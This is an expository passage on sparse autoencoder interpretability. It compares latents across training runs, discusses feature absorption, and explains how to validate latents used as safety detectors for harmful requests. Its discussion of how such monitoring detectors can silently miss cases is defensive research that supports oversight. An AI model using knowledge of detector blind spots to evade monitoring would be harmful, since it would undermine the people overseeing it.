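*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) measures where the differences between runs lie. It defines a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and matches the energy in one SAE to latents in another that fire on the same tokens. One latent's energy can be divided among several matches. The discrepancy between the two SAEs is larger when the matched latents agree less.

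The study trained five SAEs at each of two widths on three small language models, including GPT-2 small. The strongest latents, which together held about 50% of the energy, accounted for 16–29% of the discrepancy. The weakest, with about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Per unit of energy, the weakest latents contributed roughly 5 to 12 times as much as the strongest. These are ranges of averages without confidence intervals, and the study did not examine latents for safety-relevant concepts. A latent can also have low energy because it fires often but weakly, so the result is only partly about rare latents.

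Latents from different runs can have the same label but differ in coverage. In an even smaller model trained on children's stories, one latent from each of two runs had "mom", "dad" and "my" among its top words. The matching assigned about 99% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's energy.

Absorption could produce a similar mismatch. Suppose a general latent always fires with the same strength, but covers every case in one run and misses 20% in another. On the similarity measure that Suvorikova and colleagues use, the two latents would score 0.89 out of 1 and look like a good match. In a simplified model with only a general and a specific latent in each SAE, the best matching assigns the missing 20% of the energy to the latent that absorbed it. Comparing SAEs this way might therefore reveal absorption without labels, but only if one of them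 had kept the general latent intact. For that reason, comparing an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE may be more informative than comparing two ordinary ones.

### Using latents as detectors

Anyone who proposes a latent as a detector should report its recall on each kind of case, as well as its top-activating examples. An overall recall of 90% could mean that the latent misses one case in ten at random, or that it misses every request about fraud. Recall measured on a small sample is also uncertain. If a latent fires on all 60 fraud requests in a test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. With 20 requests, it could be as high as 14%.

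The next step is to train a dense probe for the same concept and compare the two on unfamiliar prompts. When the probe detects a case that the latent misses, splitting the probe's score shows whether the evidence is in other latents or in the reconstruction error. If the concept is already known and labels are available, the probe may also be the better detector. Barez and colleagues say that supervised methods may be more reliable for targeted analysis.

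Their survey also recommends three causal tests. Removing the latent should remove the concept from the model's response, activating it alone should produce the concept, and it should have no unrelated effects. The first test can detect absorption only if it includes prompts that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. For example, the "starts with S" latent is off on "short", so removing it there changes nothing. Researchers who tested only words that activate the latent would miss this gap.

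A good average interpretability score for the whole SAE is not a substitute for these tests. Smith and colleagues warn that an average over latents can hide a few unreadable ones that fire very often. Suppose 9,900 latents are clear but each fires on one token in 10,000, while 100 are unreadable and each fires on one token in five. The average score would be excellent, yet about 95% of the latents active on a typical token would be unreadable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires. However, even the weighted average is uninformative about a rare latent, such as one for harmful intent, because that latent contributes almost nothing to it.

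A latent's label should also cover only what the tests support. A latent that has passed tests on weapons and fraud requests should be labeled a detector of those requests. Calling it a "harmful intent" latent could lead an overseer to rely on it for self-harm or blackmail, where it may never fire.
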